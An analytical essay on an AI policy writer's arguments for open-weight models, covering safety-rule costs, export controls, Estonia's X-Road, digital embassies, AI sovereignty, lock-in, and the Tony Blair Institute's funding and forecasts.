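By August 2026 the argument in Washington had moved to testing. The White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). An article in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposed excusing them from risk requirements. That seems right, and McBride's case against bans doesn't depend on the exemption. Officials have since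 considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, a Chinese model.

### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at two state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, McBride's former co-writer. These measures mostly require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

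Alexander guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to around 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands. The United States has about ten times China's computing power, so on his figures safety rules would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

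He thinks chips matter far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing large chip sales to China could cut that to about twice as much. The projection weakens McBride's more dismissive remarks about chip controls, because China would still add far less computing power than the United States even if smuggling continued.

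Alexander's cost estimates are less of an answer to McBride's case for open models. None of the measures Alexander costed stops a developer from publishing weights, the restriction McBride fears most. Alexander was also measuring who can train the best model, while McBride cares more about whose models people use. A fixed testing cost would also take up a larger share of a nonprofit's budget. Alexander's $25 million is about a sixth of the $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed to the Allen Institute's open models, although the bills he discusses are aimed at much larger companies.

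### What McBride would keep

McBride accepts some controls. He and Mittelsteadt would keep the Commerce Department's power to restrict AI systems built for particular sensitive applications, as well as "catch-all" controls, which cover any product that could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons. They wrote that existing law could probably stop the export of an AI system if officials found that it could provide such help. They also wanted the United States to lead in writing international technical standards.

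The catch-all power is poorly suited to open models. American export law generally doesn't cover software that is already public, so officials would have to discover the danger before release. That requires early testing, which the essay doesn't discuss. The condition may also be closer to being met than it was in 2024. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that four leading American developers disclosed in summer 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. They also argue that current export rules may be making biological weapons more likely.

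McBride has co-authored a proposal for a body that could do such testing. It appeared in a September 2024 Tony Blair Institute report on Britain's planned AI legislation, which he co-authored with five others and which is summarised in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024). The report recommended giving the existing authority in each sector more money and expertise to regulate AI, rather than creating a general AI regulator. The AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would be independent of government departments and concentrate on science, without becoming a regulator. According to a note attached to the summary, co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point, so the report is only moderate evidence of McBride's own view.

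His attitude to warnings about AI is clearer in an article he co-wrote that month for MIT Technology Review, *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (Simon, McBride and Altay, 2024). They cited an Alan Turing Institute study of more than 100 national elections since 2023, which found AI interference in 19 and no clear sign that it had changed a result. They explained that people are hard to persuade, that most messages never reach their audience, and that votes depend heavily on identity and existing loyalties. They still called the AI-assisted harassment of female politicians deplorable. Simon and Altay, without McBride, looked back at the 2024 elections in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen.

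The article shows that McBride wants evidence of harm before he accepts an alarming forecast. This approach worked well for elections, but it is riskier for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a pathogen or an attack on a power grid needs to succeed only once, while a false video has to persuade many people before it can change an election.

McBride doesn't appear to have published a full statement on catastrophic risk from AI, and no critic seems to have named him and answered his case for open models at length. In his essays, he doesn't say which capabilities would make him want a model's weights withheld.

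## Digital government, from Estonia to AI sovereignty

Before he wrote about open models, McBride studied how governments exchange and publish data, starting with Estonia. Estonian ministries have run separate IT systems since independence in 1991, according to *Estonia’s X-Road*, published by GovInsider. In 2001 the government launched X-Road, which lets those systems exchange data without merging them into a central database.

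Suppose the tax board is preparing a parent's tax return and needs to find out from the population register how many children she has. The tax board's software sends the question to a gateway computer called a security server, which signs and encrypts it and sends it over the internet directly to the register's security server. That server checks that the question came from the tax board and that the register allows the tax board to ask it. The register then looks up the answer and sends it back the same way, and both sides keep a signed, time-stamped record. The tax board learns the number of children without getting a copy of the register. A central operator keeps the list of members, but the data doesn't pass through it.

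VentureBeat's *How Estonia paved the way for e-government* reports that most Estonians can pay their annual taxes in a couple of minutes because much of the data comes automatically from other bodies. X-Road, which now connects more than 450 organisations, is one layer of a larger system that also includes the registers, secure digital identity and the websites people use. Margetts and Naumann (2017), in *Government as a Platform*, judged that Estonia had come closest to giving its agencies a shared base for building services.

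An agency can also replace its database without disturbing the others, as long as the new one handles the same queries. McBride's later work on AI recommends the same arrangement for models.

### Open data and AI in public administration

X-Road gives data only to organisations with permission. Estonia was much slower to provide open government data, which a state publishes for anyone to use. McBride, Maarja Toots, Tarmo Kalvet and Robert Krimmer examined the contrast in a 2018 case study, *Leader in e-Government, Laggard in Open Data*. In 2020 McBride and three other co-authors published an action-research study, in which they tried to improve Estonia's open-data arrangements while studying them. They reported improvement, though they were partly assessing their own work.

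His best-known paper on open data is about Chicago, which used published records, such as past violations and nearby sanitation complaints, to predict which restaurants were likely to break food-safety rules, so that inspectors could visit those first. In 2019 McBride and four colleagues traced how the project came about and identified six factors: motivated participants, innovative leaders, good communication, an existing data portal, outside funding and agile development. They called the combination a "perfect storm". The case suggests that publishing data achieves little by itself, and the same is probably true of publishing a model's weights. A single case can't show, however, that another city with the same six advantages would succeed.

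McBride worked with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the political scientist Helen Margetts on the Oxford project on AI and bureaucracy. The Oxford Internet Institute's description of the project includes no findings, so the support for McBride's claims about AI in government comes mainly from his policy papers.

### Keeping a state running in a crisis

*Government Resilience in the Digital Age* (Raieste, Rebane and colleagues, 2024) is the first of those papers to deal with survival in a crisis. McBride wrote it with two Estonian public officials and Andres Raieste, an executive at Nortal, a company that builds digital systems for governments. McBride and Raieste presented it at the Tallinn Digital Summit on 20 November 2024 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, 2024).

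They imagine a war or natural disaster that destroys data centres, makes electricity unreliable and damages the phone network. Digital identity and the services that depend on it fail. Later, much of the country becomes uninhabitable, and the government, possibly in exile, still has to record who its citizens are and what they own. Families abroad still need schoolbooks in their own language.

To survive this, a state needs digital records that officials can reach from anywhere, officials who can work away from the office, and several ways of connecting to the internet, including satellites. Raieste and colleagues recommend spending at least 10% of the government's IT budget on cybersecurity and creating a central body with the power to run exercises and find weak links between agencies. In one exercise, officials lose their building during a cyberattack, just as demand for their service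 peaks.

Their most distinctive recommendation is to keep part of the state's infrastructure abroad. Estonia already has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg that holds backups of important registers. The planners had expected a crisis to last weeks or months, but the war in Ukraine showed that one could last years. Raieste and colleagues therefore propose a "digital embassy", from which a government could run its services as well as restore its files.

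They also claim that digital registers are more reliable than paper ones, especially in a crisis. This is doubtful for the first few days of their own scenario, when there may be no power or phone network. The claim is stronger for a long exile, since a government can copy a digital register abroad much more easily than a paper one.

McBride developed the idea in the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026). The institute's press release, *Governments Must Have “Digital Back-Ups” to Keep Services Running During Future Crises* (2026), names him as the author. The paper describes four levels of foreign support: storing backups, restarting systems, keeping whole public services running, and renting computing power or AI that the country couldn't provide itself. Ukraine moved its data abroad in 2022, largely through emergency arrangements with technology companies.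 McBride wants governments to negotiate the legal terms before they need them.

A digital embassy protects a state's data from missiles at home but makes the state depend on the host country. Estonia keeps control of encryption and access, and Luxembourg has promised not to interfere. Diplomatic law doesn't automatically cover such sites, so their legal protection comes from a special agreement between the two countries. Estonia has never had to run its government from Luxembourg, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work in a crisis.

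For AI, Raieste and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, in which an agency builds in any outside AI service as a feature it can switch off. If the supplier fails, the public service becomes slower or less convenient but keeps running.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

In January 2026 McBride and four colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole in the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). The institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026) lists him as a co-author with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander.

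They reject full self-sufficiency mainly because of its cost. The chips for Colossus 2, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, probably cost more than the $6 billion the company raised in a 2024 funding round. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. Even a country that could pay for a data centre would need foreign chips, since Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, also concluded in February 2026 that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence.

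McBride and his co-authors define sovereignty instead as a state's ability to choose deliberately how it uses and governs AI. They offer three options for each part of the system, from electricity to applications. A government can control what it can't risk losing, such as sensitive data. It can steer other parts through regulation, purchasing and technical standards. It can depend on foreign suppliers for the rest, preferably on terms it has negotiated and can change.

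The paper therefore advises most governments to buy enough computing power to run AI models for essential services and leave the training of frontier models to others. They should negotiate multi-year access to the best foreign models, with guaranteed capacity and clauses against interruption, and small states should bargain together. Contracts should let an agency move its data and models to another supplier. The paper also recommends adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs, training civil servants, and planning electricity supply and data centres together.

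This is sensible advice, but the paper defines sovereignty very loosely. It examines Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, France, India and Brazil, and presents all six as exercising sovereignty in their own way. Its main example from Kenya is a $1 billion data-centre project led by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The paper comes closest to describing failure in its account of "taker dependence", in which a government adopts a foreign system whole and has little ability to change or inspect it. It would be more useful to know how much of that ability a government needs to be sovereign.

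Open models are also less central in the paper than in McBride's essays for Just Security. The paper presents them as one tool among several and puts access to frontier models first.

### Open models and lock-in

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (February 2026) gives openness a much larger role. It lists Guy Ward-Jackson as lead author and doesn't mention McBride, so its arguments are best read as the institute's. The outside experts in its acknowledgements include Dean Ball, McBride's former co-writer.

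The paper builds on the January one and warns that a country can still become locked in to a supplier whose models are free. In vertical lock-in, adopting a model leads a country to adopt other products tied to it. Huawei, for example, has offered DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. A ministry that starts with the free model may end up depending on Huawei's cloud, and perhaps on its chips and technical standards.

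Horizontal lock-in comes from what users build on top of a model. A government might write hundreds of applications around the behavior and formats of one model family, then have to change them all before it can use another. Common interfaces reduce this work. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

The institute advises against building a national language model from scratch, as the Netherlands is doing. It expects such a model to fall behind within months, and the country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The money would do more good spent on data, software tools and people who can adapt existing models. A national project can still be worthwhile for the skills it develops, and the institute suggests basing it on an existing open model.

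Some of its examples don't fit this advice. It presents the Emirati and Swedish national models as adaptations of existing ones, but the models it cites, Falcon 40B and GPT-SW3, were trained from scratch. So was Fugaku-LLM, the Japanese model that the January paper uses to illustrate fine-tuning. All three soon fell behind the frontier, which supports the warning about obsolescence. But their developers gained experience of training a model from scratch, which is part of the expertise the institute wants countries to have.

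In March, the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) applied the argument to Britain. It proposes a national laboratory to adapt open models, maintain shared software and build tools for government. The laboratory would grow out of the Incubator for AI, an existing government team. One of that team's first tools, Redbox, was meant for complex document analysis, but most officials only wanted secure access to an ordinary chatbot, and the team retired it as commercial products improved. The proposed laboratory could face the same problem, because many departments may be happy with a product they can buy.

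### Can open models give both influence and independence?

In his security argument, McBride claims that the country supplying open models gains influence over the people who use them. The sovereignty argument is that openness makes users less dependent on their suppliers. If both are entirely right, it is hard to see how the supplier keeps its influence.

Estonia publishes its X-Road software under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and more than 20 countries have adapted it. Although Estonia can't switch off their copies, *Estonia’s digital diplomacy*, a journal article based partly on interviews with officials, argues that sharing X-Road extends Estonia's influence and helps it shape norms among friendly countries. Cybernetica's *Estonian Interoperability Framework X-Road* traces the link between the Finnish and Estonian systems to a redesign in 2014 and 2015. The two countries also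 set up a joint institute to develop the software, and Iceland later joined it.

Estonia's influence comes from running something its neighbours want to keep using, and those neighbours have a say in how it develops. An open model could work similarly. Its maker would have influence as long as it kept releasing good versions and useful tools, while users would stay independent as long as they were able to leave. But no joint institute gives foreign governments a say over Llama, Gemma or Qwen, so users have less protection if the maker changes direction.

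The maker of an open model has little influence over a country that can switch to another with almost no effort, and the rapid turnover among popular open models suggests that switching is often this easy. But if a country can't run the model without the supplier's cloud and engineers, the supplier has plenty of influence and the country has little real independence. A Chinese model on Huawei's cloud is therefore a bigger security concern than the same model on a ministry's own computers, a distinction McBride's 2024 essays don't draw clearly.

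The 18-day worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 cut off any foreign agency that relied on them, through no fault of its own. A contract would have been little help, because an American company can't promise to disobey an American export order. Chatham House suggests that many middle powers should commit to either the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, but the shutdown shows that such a guarantee could be fragile.

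An agency running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. If Washington had issued the same order about Google, Ukraine could have kept using its copy of Gemma, because Washington couldn't have withdrawn the weights. McBride's policy would bring the United States customers and goodwill, but it would also mean giving up the power to cut off foreign users.

Eighteen days is a short test, though. An agency could get through it with a weaker local model, or by switching off its AI features as Raieste and colleagues recommend. After two years without new American releases, its old American model would compare poorly with the latest Chinese one, and the agency would have good reason to change supplier.

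### The institute's backers and forecasts

McBride's recent papers come from an institute whose links to technology companies have drawn criticism. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2025 that the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged the institute more than £250 million since 2021. The January paper acknowledges advice from staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell the kind of access the paper recommends governments negotiate.

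This is a good reason to check the institute's advice against other sources. Chatham House reached a similar conclusion about self-sufficiency, so the main claim is less likely to be just a product of the institute's funding. The institute's choice to rank access to frontier models first deserves more suspicion. None of this is evidence about McBride's own motives, and he supported open models before he worked at the institute.

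The institute's forecasts of savings from AI in the public sector are easier to criticise. Shearer and Davies, in the British political journal Renewal, note that its estimate of £40 billion met with ridicule. Much of the mockery of its 2024 forecasts concerned their use of GPT-4, a language model, to judge which work tasks AI could do. Such forecasts also tend to count time saved as money saved. When a nurse spends ten minutes less on paperwork, the health service saves money only if it then employs fewer people or gets more work done for the same pay. The institute doesn't appear to have replied to Shearer and Davies. McBride joined its staff the year after it made the forecasts.
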